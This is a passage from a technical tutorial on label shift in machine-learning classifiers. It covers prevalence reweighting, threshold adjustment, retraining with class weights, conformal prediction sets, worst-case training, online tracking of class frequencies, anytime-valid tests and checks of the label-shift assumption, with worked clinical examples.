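Suppose a model trained at 50% prevalence gives a patient a score of 0.8, and the prevalence is now 10%. The weights are 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for the positive class and 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for the negative class. Multiplying each class's predicted probability by its weight gives 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 and 0.2 × 1.8 = 0.36. These add up to 0.52, so the corrected score is 0.16/0.52, or about 0.31.

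With two classes, the arithmetic is simpler in odds. The correction multiplies each case's odds by w(positive)/w(negative), which is 1/9 here. A score of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1, which become 4 to 9.

### Moving the threshold instead

If both kinds of error are equally bad, the best decision is the more probable class, so the threshold on the corrected score is 0.5. A corrected score of 0.5 means even odds, which correspond to old odds of 9 to 1, or an old score of 0.9. A team can therefore make the same decisions without correcting the scores by raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9.

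If prevalence in the pneumonia clinic really rose from 0.1% to 6.2%, the threshold on the old score instead falls from 0.5 to about 0.015. An old score of 1% becomes 40% and one of 2% becomes 57%, so the decision now depends on whether the model can distinguish a 1% risk from a 2% risk.

Errors are rarely equally bad. Charles Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001) is a standard reference for both unequal costs and known changes in class frequencies. Flagging a case is worthwhile when the expected cost of missing it exceeds the expected cost of a false alarm, which gives this threshold for the old odds:

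(cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss) × w(negative)/w(positive)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the two factors in the example are 1/9 and 9. They cancel, so the old threshold of 0.5 is still correct.

The classifier with four scores from the section on maximum likelihood (0.99, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.01, equally common in a balanced source) shows what is at stake. At 10% prevalence, 10,000 cases would give these results:

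| Threshold on the old score | Missed cases | False alarms | Accuracy | Total cost if a miss costs 9 and a false alarm 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 205 | 1,845 | 79.5% | 3,690 |
| 0.9 | 505 | 45 | 94.5% | 4,590 |

Moving the threshold raises accuracy by 15 points, but the classifier then misses half of the positive cases, so the original threshold is better with these costs.

In a two-class problem, the correction does not change the ranking of cases, because it multiplies all the odds by the same number. If the model wrongly ranks a healthy patient as more likely to be ill than a patient who is ill, the correction will not fix that error. Measures that depend only on the ranking, such as the area under the ROC curve, stay the same for a given set of cases.

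With three or more classes, reweighting can change how cases rank by their probability of belonging to a given class. Suppose the weights for classes A, B and C are 1, 0.5 and 1.5. A case with scores (0.4, 0.6, 0) then has a 57% probability of A, and one with scores (0.5, 0, 0.5) has a 40% probability, although the second case had the higher score for A before reweighting.

### Retraining on reweighted data

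Lipton and colleagues correct the classifier by retraining it. They train a first model on half of the source data and use the other half to estimate the weights with BBSE. They then train a new model that minimises

Σᵢ w(yᵢ) × loss(xᵢ, yᵢ)

If a class has become three times as common, each error on it counts three times as much in the weighted loss. With the right weights, the expected weighted loss on source data equals the expected ordinary loss on target data. Splitting the data leaves fewer examples for each part, and Lipton and colleagues report that their method did worse than the baseline on extremely small datasets.

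A model that could learn the true probabilities would give the same predictions after retraining with class weights as after the simple correction. Retraining can help more when the model is too simple to fit every case, because the weights then affect which errors it makes.

Deep networks often fit every training case. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs on 5,000 images of each, giving one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images a network labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, they had no clear effect. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on a test image, compared with 78% of models that differed only in their random starting point. The first figure compares majority votes over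 nine runs, which makes agreement more likely. A language model they fine-tuned to recognise paraphrases behaved the same way. When they simulated label shift with ten classes, weighting improved accuracy at first, but the benefit faded as training continued.

The loss function explains much of this. Once a network classifies every training case correctly, training can keep lowering the loss by making the network's scores more extreme. The loss on a case then shrinks roughly like e^(−m), where m is the margin by which the correct class's logit exceeds the other. Multiplying that loss by 256 is equivalent to reducing m by log 256, or about 5.5. As the margins grow, this fixed difference matters less and less.

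*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) gives a formal account of the effect. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) notes that the weights can still influence how well a network generalises when training stops after a finite number of steps, as it does in practice.

Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularisation, which penalises large network parameters, and batch normalisation each restored some of the weights' effect, and that dropout did not. But the strength of the correction then depends on a regularisation setting unrelated to the class frequencies, and nobody knows how to choose it to get the right correction.

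Adjusting the outputs avoids this problem and takes almost no computation, so a team can repeat it whenever the estimate changes. However, it requires calibrated scores. Combining the two methods is risky, because if training with the weights has already changed the model's scores, adjusting them counts the shift twice.

### How much accuracy the adjustment adds

Alexandari and colleagues measured how much accuracy improved over the original predictions when they ran EM and then applied this adjustment. The table shows the median gain in percentage points at their largest sample sizes (1,500 validation images for the retinal data, 8,000 for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for CIFAR-100).

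| Dataset and shift | No recalibration | Temperature scaling | BCTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal images, healthy share from 73% to 90% | 1.6 | 2.1 | 3.7 |
| Retinal images, healthy share from 73% to 50% | 2.2 | 2.7 | 4.6 |
| CIFAR-10, severe shift (α = 0.1) | 5.3 | 5.5 | 5.8 |
| CIFAR-10, mild shift (α = 10) | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-100, severe shift (α = 0.1) | 14.2 | 24.9 | 24.3 |
| CIFAR-100, mild shift (α = 10) | 11.9 | 20.9 | 21.1 |

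On the retinal images, recalibrating with BCTS roughly doubled the gain in accuracy. Some of that increase is probably unrelated to the new frequencies, since the bias terms in BCTS can change the predicted class even when the population stays the same. With 500 validation images and a healthy share of 50%, BCTS raised the gain from 2.0 to 3.8 points even though it made EM's estimated weights slightly worse.

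The CIFAR-100 results are harder to explain. Under the mild shift, a typical class's share moves from 1% to about 0.7% or 1.3%, which should change few predictions. On CIFAR-10, correcting for a shift with the same α gained less than one point.

Most of the 21-point gain in accuracy must come from something other than adapting to the new frequencies, possibly a difference in how the baseline predictions were made. Better weights cannot explain it, because EM after BCTS estimated the weights with a mean squared error of 0.088, little better than the error of about 0.099 from assuming no shift. Without recalibration, EM's error was 0.363, nearly four times that of assuming no shift, but the reported accuracy still rose by 12 points. Bias terms cannot explain the gain either, because temperature scaling has none and gained almost as much as BCTS. The CIFAR-10 and retinal results are a better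 guide to what the adjustment can achieve.

### When correcting does harm

Correcting for an estimated shift can make a classifier less accurate even if the population has not changed. The weak three-class classifier from the section on BBSE is right 40% of the time and makes each possible error 30% of the time. If all three classes are still equally common, each share estimated from 1,000 target cases has a standard error of 15 percentage points, so an estimate of 48%, 33% and 19% would not be unusual. Correcting calibrated scores with that estimate would make the classifier predict the first class every time, and its accuracy would fall from 40% to 33%.

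Uncalibrated scores can reduce accuracy even when the weights are exactly right. Suppose a classifier trained on balanced classes is right 84% of the time on each class but always gives a confidence of 74%, and the prevalence falls to 20%. A positive prediction is now correct 57% of the time, but adjusting the 74% score for the new prevalence gives 42%. The classifier would then label everyone negative, and its accuracy would fall from 84% to 80%. Alexandari and colleagues found that adjusting uncalibrated predictions with weights from BBSE or RLLS sometimes reduced accuracy, but they omitted those results to avoid suggesting that the methods themselves were harmful.

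The worst losses in their experiments came from combining biased scores with the wrong source prior. On the retinal images with temperature scaling, using label counts as the source prior lowered accuracy by 65 points when half of the patients were healthy and by 92 points, to at most 8%, when 90% were. Using the average prediction instead, with the same scores, raised accuracy by two to three points.

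Lipton and colleagues propose correcting predictions only after a test detects a shift, so unnecessary corrections happen only when the test raises a false alarm. But false alarms occur in the batches where chance has moved the predictions furthest, so the estimates from those batches are also the most exaggerated. Estimating the weights from a fresh batch after the alarm avoids this. The test does not address miscalibration, which a team has to check separately on held-out source data.

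### Prediction sets that allow for the shift

*Conformal prediction* is a standard way to build prediction sets that contain the true class at a guaranteed rate, such as 90%. In a common version, a team calculates one minus the true class's score for each labelled calibration case. It then finds the cutoff that 90% of these values do not exceed, with a small allowance for the sample size. The set for a new case contains every class for which one minus the score is no greater than the cutoff. The guarantee holds even if the scores are not calibrated, provided that the new cases come from the same population as the labelled ones.

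Label shift breaks the coverage guarantee of prediction sets when some classes are harder to predict than others. Suppose the sets contain the true class for 94% of healthy patients and 54% of ill ones. Overall coverage is 90% if 10% of patients are ill, but falls to 78% if 40% are ill.

The remedy is to count each calibration case w(y) times when finding the cutoff, an approach Podkopaev and Ramdas developed in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021). The sets are then only as reliable as the weights. This is why the sets that Li, Han and Ma built from BBSE's estimates fell short of 90%. A separate cutoff for each class needs no weights, because it keeps the rate at 90% within every class and therefore in any mix of classes, but it requires enough labelled cases of each class.

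A 90% guarantee can also mislead when many prediction sets are useless. If 400 of 1,000 patients get the set "healthy or ill", those sets are always right, so all 100 expected errors fall among the other 600 patients, an error rate of 17%. *Selecting Informative Conformal Prediction Sets with an Optimized FCR-Controlled Approach* (Solomon, Roquain and colleagues, 2026) limits the error rate among only the informative sets. The user decides what counts as informative, such as a set of at most three classes, and the method reports no set for the remaining cases.

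They also tested it on simulated data with ten classes and label shift between the training data and the target. Correcting the model's probabilities for the shift let their method report substantially more useful sets, but the effect on competing methods was inconsistent. Their calibration cases are labelled and come from the target population, so the error guarantee holds even if the correction is wrong. The method in this form therefore requires some target labels.

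### Training for the worst case

A team may have no target data at all, or the class frequencies may change too quickly to estimate. Zhang, Menon and colleagues (2020), in *Coping with Label Shift via Distributionally Robust Optimisation*, give the example of a car's camera, which sees a different mix of objects as the car crosses a city. They train one model to do as well as possible under the worst class frequencies within a chosen distance of the training frequencies:

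minimise over models: the maximum, over all π with KL(π, p) ≤ r, of Σᵧ π(y) × (average loss on class y)

Here π is a candidate set of class frequencies and r is the largest allowed KL divergence from the training frequencies p. During training, the algorithm alternates between improving the model and shifting π towards the classes with the highest loss. If π moves too far from p, the algorithm pulls it back.

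The potential benefit depends on how much the error rate varies across classes. A standard network on ImageNet had an average error of about 24%, but close to 80% on some classes, so it would make far more errors on a population rich in those classes. The researchers tested each trained model on the worst mix of classes within various distances of the training mix. Their method lowered this worst-case error by about 8 points on the training images but only about 2.5 points on the validation images. It also did better than training on balanced classes or training against the worst mix at any distance.

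Training from the start on a fixed, difficult mix made the model worse on the easy classes, perhaps because it had to learn hard patterns too early. The best value of r was 0.1, and larger values made training increasingly unstable. The chosen r did not match the range of shifts the model could withstand, so a team would have to measure that range on held-out data.

After worst-case training, the team can still adjust the model's scores if an estimate of the new frequencies becomes available. In principle, the adjustment should divide by π, the class frequencies that the weighted training simulated, instead of the frequencies in the source data.

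## How are class frequencies tracked as they change over time?

The methods described so far treat the target data as one batch, as though the class frequencies changed once and then stayed the same. In practice, they may keep changing. Flu rises and falls with the seasons, for example, so a team that runs a diagnostic model for years has to keep deciding whether the frequencies have changed and how much past data to use.

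### Why a daily test raises too many alarms

If a team tests each day's cases separately at the 5% significance level and the results are independent, its first false alarm will come after about 20 days on average, and the chance of at least one within 30 days is 79%. Pooling all the cases since deployment doesn't solve the problem, because each repeated test is another chance for the p-value to fall below 0.05.

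A Bonferroni correction for a year of daily tests would lower the significance level to 0.00014. A day's change would then have to be nearly twice as large to trigger an alarm, and the correction would not cover tests after that year.

Sequential methods are designed for repeated checks of the data. *Changepoint detectors* control the average time to a false alarm, and the best ones detect a real change with the shortest average delay. *Anytime-valid tests* limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm, no matter when the team checks the data or stops.

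### Adding up the evidence case by case

Evans and G'Sell build a changepoint detector from the same factor q(x)/p(x) that the likelihood-ratio test uses. Suppose the share of tested patients who have dengue rises from 30% to 68%. The weights are 0.68/0.30 = 2.27 for dengue and 0.32/0.70 = 0.46 for other illnesses, so a patient with score s is more or less probable during the outbreak by the factor

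λ = 2.27 s + 0.46 (1 − s)

A score of 0.8 gives 1.9, which is evidence of an outbreak. A score of 0.1 gives 0.64, which is evidence against one. The CUSUM ("cumulative sum") procedure multiplies these factors as patients arrive:

Rₜ = max(1, Rₜ₋₁) × λₜ

R starts at 1, and the team raises an alarm when it reaches a chosen threshold. Four patients with scores of 0.1, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2 would bring R to 0.64, 1.9, 3.3 and 2.7 in turn. Without the maximum in the formula, R would fall towards zero during a quiet year, and it would take many patients in a new outbreak to bring it back to 1.

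A higher threshold makes false alarms rarer but detection slower. As with the likelihood-ratio test, a model whose scores are too high will raise false alarms too often. Choosing the threshold by simulation on held-out source cases helps, because the model's scores on those cases have the same bias.

The formula also requires the new prevalence, which nobody knows in advance, so Evans and G'Sell average the evidence over a range of possible values. For each possible starting point within a recent window, their procedure multiplies the factors under each candidate prevalence and averages the products. It then uses the starting point with the largest average.

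They tried the method on records of 5,720 feverish patients aged 15 or younger from three Vietnamese hospitals, 30% of whom had dengue. They trained a classifier on 1,000 patients, using measurements such as temperature and white blood cell count, and resampled the others to simulate a sudden rise in dengue prevalence to 68%. When set to average 500 patients before a false alarm, the procedure detected the outbreak after about 26 patients using the classifier's probabilities. Giving it the exact new prevalence instead of averaging over 60% to 80% made little difference. Detection took 19 patients with a rapid antigen test, 12 with the true diagnoses, and at least 30 when the classifier's probabilities were converted to yes-or-no predictions.

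Doubling the average time to a false alarm, from 500 patients to 1,000, lengthened the detection delay by only about five patients. A general-purpose method for estimating the likelihood ratio took an average of 1,295 patients to detect the outbreak, longer than it would have taken to raise a false alarm without one.

The outbreak was simulated by resampling real patients, which guarantees that the label shift assumption holds. In a separate simulation, Evans and G'Sell tested what happens when it fails. Prevalence rose from 40% to 70%, and the detector took 29 cases to detect the change when the inputs within each class stayed the same. It took 70 cases when the two classes also moved closer together. When they partly swapped places, it took 541, which is longer than the average of 500 cases before a false alarm. Repeated general tests on the same scores took 177.

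### Choosing how much history to use

When prevalence drifts, an estimate based on recent cases has two kinds of error. A short window contains few cases, so chance has a large effect, while many of the cases in a long window are out of date.

Suppose a clinic tests 100 patients a day with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and about 14% test positive. From the Rogan–Gladen formula, the sampling variance of a prevalence estimate based on one day is

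v = 0.14 × 0.86 / (100 × 0.85²) = 0.00167

This corresponds to a standard error of 4.1 percentage points. Averaging W days divides the variance by W. If prevalence rises by d = 0.1 points (0.001) a day, the average case in the window is about W/2 days old, so the estimate is too low by dW/2. The mean squared error is therefore

(dW/2)² + v/W

Setting its derivative, d²W/2 − v/W², to zero gives

W = (2v/d²)^(1/3) = (2 × 0.00167 / 0.000001)^(1/3) ≈ 15 days

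| Window | Lag error (points) | Standard error (points) | Combined error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.05 | 4.08 | 4.08 |
| 7 days | 0.35 | 1.54 | 1.58 |
| 15 days | 0.75 | 1.05 | 1.29 |
| 30 days | 1.50 | 0.75 | 1.68 |
| 60 days | 3.00 | 0.53 | 3.05 |

The combined error is smallest with a 15-day window, where a slightly longer window would add as much squared lag error as it removes in variance. The exact length matters little near this minimum. The two errors are equal at about 19 days, where the combined error is 1.33 points.

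If prevalence drifted twice as fast, the best window would shrink to about nine days. At the original drift rate but with 1,000 patients a day, it would shrink to seven days, and the combined error would fall from 1.29 to 0.60 points. Ten times as many cases would cut the error by a factor of 3.2 if prevalence were stable, but here they cut it by a factor of only 2.2 because the window is also shortened to reduce the lag.

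The calculation treats sensitivity and specificity as known. An error in the specificity shifts every estimate by about the same amount, so it nearly cancels when the clinic compares one month with another. The estimated change between months can therefore be more reliable than the estimate for either month.

A clinic could also fit a straight line to the window and read off today's value, which removes the lag if the drift is steady. But the standard error at the end of a fitted line is about twice that of a simple average, and the line overshoots when the epidemic changes direction.

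### Adapting the classifier as cases arrive

Online methods also use each new estimate to update the classifier. *Online Feature Updates Improve Online (Generalized) Label Shift Adaptation* (2024) notes that most of these algorithms have guarantees on *regret*, the extra loss compared with an ideal classifier chosen in hindsight. *Static regret* compares against the best single classifier for the whole period, while *dynamic regret* compares against the best classifier for each step.

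Suppose the best year-round classifier makes 10 errors per 100 patients, while the best summer and winter classifiers each make 6 in their own season. A method that makes 10 errors per 100 patients has no static regret, but its dynamic regret is 4 errors per 100 patients. Low static regret is therefore a weak guarantee when the frequencies change a lot.

*Online Adaptation to Label Distribution Shift* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) leaves the classifier unchanged and updates only the class weights that multiply its outputs. It shows that a single unlabelled case gives an unbiased BBSE estimate of the class frequencies. With the clinic's error rates, a positive prediction gives an estimated prevalence of 112% and a negative one gives −6%. Neither value is possible, but the average of these estimates over many cases approaches the true prevalence.

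Wu and colleagues offer two main ways to use these estimates. *Follow the history* averages all of them. *Online gradient descent* moves the weights in small steps toward lower estimated error. They prove that both methods' average static regret over T cases shrinks roughly like 1/√T. The proofs require label shift and an accurately measured, invertible confusion matrix. The proof for gradient descent also requires the expected error to be a convex function of the weights, which they observed only approximately. The proof for follow the history also requires the best weights to be those implied by the true frequencies, which is roughly the case for a well-calibrated model.

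They also tried averaging over a fixed window. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, a stream of 100,000 images moved between 55% dogs and 55% cats, either gradually or back and forth. The table shows the percentage of images each method misclassified.

| Method | Gradual change | Period of 100 | Period of 1,000 | Period of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 11.63 | 11.63 | 11.62 | 11.63 |
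| Best fixed weights, chosen in hindsight | 10.24 | 10.25 | 10.24 | 10.24 |
| Follow the history | 10.36 | 10.27 | 10.25 | 10.33 |
| Window of 100 | 10.19 | 12.15 | 8.85 | 8.46 |
| Window of 1,000 | 9.52 | 10.25 | 11.16 | 7.84 |
| Gradient descent | 9.75 | 10.24 | 10.21 | 10.05 |

A window much shorter than the period worked best, but one as long as the period did badly, probably because it still consists mostly of images from the previous mix after each switch. Gradient descent was never much worse than the best fixed weights, so Wu and colleagues recommend it as the default.

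The gains were smaller on a real stream of 58,437 computer science papers in 23 categories, in order of submission. The error was 27.2% without adaptation, 25.6% with the best fixed weights and 25.5% with gradient descent. Using a window of 100 papers raised the error to 30.1%, as expected with an average of only about four papers per category.

**Updating the model.** In *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2022) update the classifier's parameters. They measure its loss on the labelled source cases of each class, weight these losses by BBSE's estimate of the current class frequencies, and take a gradient step to reduce the total. The best step size depends on how fast the frequencies change, which is unknown, so their algorithm, ATLAS, runs several copies of the classifier with different step sizes and gives more weight to those with a lower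 estimated loss so far.

They prove that the expected dynamic regret over T steps grows no faster than V^(1/3) T^(2/3), where V is the sum of the changes in class frequencies between consecutive steps. The proof assumes an invertible confusion matrix, plenty of labelled source data and a loss that is convex in the model's parameters. The loss is convex for logistic regression, but not when all the layers of a deep network are trained. Bai and colleagues object that the convexity assumption behind gradient descent on the weights is hard to justify, because the error depends on which class has the highest score and so changes in jumps.

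In a CIFAR-10 test where the class mix switched at random, the error was 20.8% without adaptation, 17.1% with follow the history and 15.0% with ATLAS. When the mix changed slowly and steadily, ATLAS did slightly worse than a single copy with a small fixed step size (15.8% against 15.5%).

In *Online Label Shift*, Baby, Garg and colleagues (2023) track the class frequencies separately from the classifier. They feed the noisy BBSE estimates to an *online regression* algorithm, which tracks a moving quantity, and use the result to reweight the original classifier's outputs. The algorithm averages over long stretches when the frequencies are stable and short ones when they are not, in effect adjusting the window length automatically.

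Their guarantee for dynamic regret has the same V^(1/3) T^(2/3) rate, and they prove that no method can improve on it in the worst case, apart from logarithmic factors. The exponents follow from the clinic example, where the error with the best window is proportional to the cube root of the daily drift d. A total drift of V over T days means d = V/T, so the total error is proportional to T (V/T)^(1/3) = V^(1/3) T^(2/3). If the drift continues at the same pace, the average regret per day therefore need not fall to zero, however long the classifier runs.

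The classifier can be of any kind, including a random forest, because the proof does not require a convex loss. It does require the loss to change smoothly with the estimated frequencies. The proof also treats the confusion matrix as known, which Baby and colleagues justify by assuming that the number of steps is at most on the order of the square root of the number of labelled source cases. Taken literally, 1,000 steps would require about a million labelled cases.

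Baby and colleagues tested the method over 1,000 steps, with 10 new cases at each step. On CIFAR-10 with random switching, its error was 10%, compared with 16% without adaptation, 11% for follow the history and 13% for ATLAS. With a smooth, wave-like change, it did no better than follow the history or a fixed window. ATLAS had beaten follow the history in the 2022 tests. It may have done worse here because it needs held-out labelled cases to retrain the model, and Baby and colleagues deliberately held out fewer. Reweighting with the true frequencies would have reduced the method's error to 5.4%, so a little under half of its errors came from having to estimate them.

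### Carrying a Dirichlet prior forward

A Bayesian tracker keeps a running tally for each class and uses the tallies as the Dirichlet prior for the next batch. After each day, it multiplies the old tallies by a fixed factor below 1 and adds the corrected class probabilities of the new cases. If the classifier separated the classes perfectly, keeping 87.5% of the tally each day would give the cases an average age of seven days and the same sampling error as a 15-day window. The tracker responds more slowly when the classifier is uncertain, because yesterday's frequencies influence how it counts today's ambiguous cases.

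Hu and Barria's dynamic priors also change with the latest estimate. LEIP, by Zhang and colleagues, updates its class frequencies after every case, but in its original form it is not suited to a live stream because it needs the whole batch to sort the cases by confidence.

### Tests that allow stopping at any time

An *e-value* is a non-negative number, calculated from data, whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It works like the payoff from a one-dollar bet against that hypothesis, and multiplying the e-values of successive cases is like reinvesting the winnings. If the null hypothesis is true, the product has at most an α chance of ever exceeding 1/α, a result called *Ville's inequality*. A tester who stops and raises an alarm as soon as the product exceeds 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, even if they check after every case and never planned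 a sample size.

Choi (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections*, uses e-values to check a correction that a team has already chosen, as a few true labels arrive. For a case with input x and true label y, the e-value is the probability that the corrected model gave to y, divided by the probability that the original model gave it:

e = w(y) / Σⱼ w(j) p(j | x)

Suppose a clinic believes that prevalence has risen from 10% to 30%, so the weights are 3 for ill patients and 0.78 for healthy ones. For a patient with an original score of 0.4, the denominator is 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 0.78 = 1.67. The e-value is 1.8 if the patient is ill and 0.47 if not. If the original model is right, the expected e-value is 0.4 × 1.8 + 0.6 × 0.47 = 1, so the bet is fair. If the correction is right, the product of the e-values would typically pass 20 after about 14 such patients.

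The clinic must fix the weights before it sees the labels, though it may estimate them from an earlier, separate batch. Wrong weights make the test slower but don't increase false alarms. Passing the test means that the correction predicts better than no correction, but the correction may still be too large or too small.

Choi tested the method on simulated predictions of a continuous quantity. The false-alarm rate was 3.3% over 200 observations. When the shift was real, the test confirmed the correction within 50 observations in 96% of trials, compared with 99% for a conventional test designed for exactly 50. The test is vulnerable to miscalibration because its null hypothesis is that the original model's probabilities are correct. When the true variance was twice the model's predicted variance, the false-alarm rate rose to 36% without any label shift.

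*Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* avoids this dependence. In each round, the tester receives a few labelled cases and a larger number of unlabelled ones, trains a model on the first group and predicts the labels of the second. A score K₀ summarises the predictions and is higher when more of them are positive. The tester then repeats the whole procedure on M datasets drawn from the old population, which gives scores K₁ to K_M, and calculates

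e = (M + 1) K₀ / (K₀ + K₁ + … + K_M)

If nothing has changed, the new dataset is one of M + 1 interchangeable ones. Its expected share of the total score is 1/(M + 1), so the expected value of e is 1, however inaccurate the model is. A poor model only makes the test less powerful. However, the tester needs many samples from the old population, or a good approximation to it, and errors in the approximation can cause extra false alarms. Also, a change can be attributed to the class frequencies only if label shift holds.

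One experiment used Californian census data to test whether private health insurance had become more common between 2017 and 2019. With 50 labelled and 100 unlabelled people in each round, betting on predictions had more power than either prediction-powered inference or a test that used only the labels. Another experiment tested whether one language model solved more maths problems than another. Each round had 10 answers with known correctness and 10 or 60 that only a judge model had graded. Adding the new bets to the existing tests increased their power, but this is valid only if the judge is equally accurate on both models' answers.

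## When does the label-shift assumption hold, and how can its failure be noticed?

Methods based on label shift treat every change in a classifier's predictions as the result of a change in class frequencies. If the members of a class also start to look different, the classifier's error rates change, which biases the estimated prevalence.

The assumption is safest when someone chose the source cases by class. Damke and Hüllermeier (2026), in *Distribution Matching for Graph Quantification under Structural Covariate Shift*, give the example of a case-control study, in which researchers decide in advance how many ill and healthy people to include. Prevalence then differs between the study and the general population for a reason unrelated to symptoms. Even so, the ill and healthy participants must resemble the ill and healthy people the classifier will be used on. If the researchers recruited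 severe cases from a hospital and healthy volunteers from a university, the assumption fails from the start.

### What a change in error rates does to the estimate

Suppose a test has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and 10% of the population is ill. The table shows the prevalence that the Rogan–Gladen formula gives if the error rates change but the analyst keeps using the old ones.

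| What changes | True prevalence | Share testing positive | Estimated prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 13.5% | 10.0% |
| Specificity falls to 90% | 10% | 18.0% | 15.3% |
| Sensitivity falls to 70% | 10% | 11.5% | 7.6% |
| Prevalence rises | 15.3% | 18.0% | 15.3% |

The second and fourth rows are identical in everything the analyst can see. In general, for a true prevalence q, the error in the estimate is

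[(1 − q) × (fall in specificity) − q × (fall in sensitivity)] / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

with the old error rates in the denominator. When few people are ill, a loss of specificity therefore matters far more than an equal loss of sensitivity. More data do not help. With 1,000 people, the estimate of 15.3% has a standard error of 1.4 points, and a larger sample would only narrow the interval around the wrong value.

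The mistake also affects decisions about individual patients. An analyst who believes the 15.3% estimate will conclude that 76% of people who test positive are ill, when the true figure has fallen from 67% to 50%.

### Why error rates change along with prevalence

Published studies of diagnostic tests suggest that such changes are common. Across 23 meta-analyses covering 416 studies, sensitivity or specificity differed by up to 40 percentage points between the lowest and highest prevalence within a meta-analysis. The association with prevalence was statistically significant in eight meta-analyses. For CT scans that look for blood clots in the lungs, sensitivity rose from 69% to 98% and specificity fell from 97% to 58% as prevalence rose from 25% to 82%.

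In that collection, only specificity had a consistent trend, falling as prevalence rose. In a larger collection of 6,909 studies, sensitivity also rose with prevalence. Between the quarter of studies with the lowest prevalence and the quarter with the highest, the odds that a test recognised an ill person were multiplied by 1.47, and the odds that it cleared a healthy one by 0.47. For the test in the table, those ratios would raise the sensitivity from 90% to 93% and lower the specificity from 95% to 90%. If prevalence rose from 10% to 30% at the same time, the formula, using the original sensitivity and specificity, would give an estimate of 35%, overstating the rise.

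These figures compare studies with different locations, patients and diagnostic standards, so they do not show how much the error rates at a single clinic would change between August and January.

One reason is that many diseases are a matter of degree. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* simulates a disease defined as having a continuous trait above a fixed threshold. When the population's average rises, more people cross the threshold. The ill are then further above it on average and easier to recognise, while more of the healthy are just below it and easier to mistake for ill. In the simulation, sensitivity and specificity varied by 30%. The same happens when a test moves between settings. A test developed on patients whom doctors already suspected of having a disease usually has lower sensitivity and higher specificity when it screens the general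 public.

Other changes may coincide with a change in prevalence. Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023), in *RLSbench*, illustrate this with COVID-19. As the share of positive tests changed, so did the treatments, the ages of the infected and the virus itself. Each of these changes could alter the data a classifier receives about infected patients, though the paper does not measure this effect.

Lipton and colleagues add that neither the label-shift nor the covariate-shift assumption holds when an unobserved variable influences both the inputs and the labels. Age could be such a variable if it affects both the risk of pneumonia and the appearance of a healthy lung. They still consider label shift a useful approximation in small samples, where a slight violation of the assumption may matter less than random sampling variation.

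### Checking whether the scores still fit

Under label shift, the target scores must be a mixture of the source scores for each class. Vaz and colleagues turn this into a test for two classes:

1. Find the mixture of the two source distributions that comes closest to the target scores, and record the remaining gap. (The gap can be the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, for example.)
2. Estimate the prevalence and a smooth score distribution for each class.
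3. Use these to simulate many source and target samples of the original sizes, so that the assumption holds in every simulation.
4. Calculate the gap for each simulation. The p-value is the share of simulated gaps at least as large as the real one. (The paper's pseudocode has this inequality the wrong way round.)

In the HDy example from the section on quantification, the second of the four bins held 10% of the source positives and 20% of the negatives, so no mixture of the two classes can have more than 20% in that bin. If the target has 30%, 35%, 20% and 15% in the four bins, the closest mixture has 35% positives, and its cumulative shares still differ from the target's by 12.5 points. With a few hundred cases in each sample, chance would rarely produce a gap that large.

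This check of the label-shift assumption needs continuous scores. With yes-or-no predictions, any positive rate between 5% and 90% fits some prevalence for the test in the table, so the 18% gives no reason to doubt the assumption.

The test and the ratio estimator's requirement, which Vaz and colleagues call *weak prior shift*, both concern only the score. The test therefore does not flag changes that leave the estimate unaffected.

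But data can pass the test even when the assumption is false. Vaz and colleagues give a case in which the positives' scores keep their old distribution and the negatives' scores shift to match it. The target scores then have the same distribution as those of an all-positive sample, whatever the true prevalence is. In their simulations, the test had the correct false-alarm rate and usually had high power, but the power dropped when the negatives changed in this way.

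A milder version of this case produces the false rise in the table. Suppose 5.9% of healthy people begin to score just like ill people. Specificity falls from 95% to 90%, and the whole distribution of scores becomes exactly what a prevalence of 15.3% would produce, so no amount of data would let the mixture test detect the change.

### Comparing the inputs after reweighting

Lipton and colleagues suggest a check that can use more of the input. Under label shift, weighting each source case by w(y) should make the source inputs resemble the target inputs. They measure the remaining difference as

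‖ (1/n) Σᵢ ŵ(yᵢ) φ(xᵢ) − (1/m) Σⱼ φ(x′ⱼ) ‖²

where the first sum covers the n source cases, the second covers the m target cases, and φ(x) is a list of features of the input. (A *kernel*, a function that measures the similarity of two inputs, makes it possible to use very long lists without writing them out.) If label shift is a good approximation, the difference should be about as large as sampling error and the error in the weights would produce.

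With age as the only feature, the check compares two averages. Suppose ill people are 70 years old on average and healthy people 50, and neither average has changed. In the example with the false rise, the true prevalence is 10%, so the target average is 52. The source cases, reweighted to the estimated prevalence of 15.3%, average 53.1. The ages don't match the estimate, even though the scores fit it. If ages have a standard deviation of 15 years, a sample of 1,000 target cases would barely reveal the gap, which is only about two standard errors.

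The result depends on which features are compared. Comparing the predicted labels would be pointless, because BBSE chooses its weights to make them match. Comparing everything in the input could flag changes that do not affect the classifier, such as a different mix of patients' postcodes. Lipton and colleagues give no exact cut-off for the difference, so a team would have to find one by simulation.

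Neither check can detect a change in what the labels mean. Damke and Hüllermeier give the example of sorting articles into local and world news, where the correct label depends on where the reader lives. If the readers move, the correct labels change, but the articles and the classifier's scores stay the same.

### Labelling a few target cases

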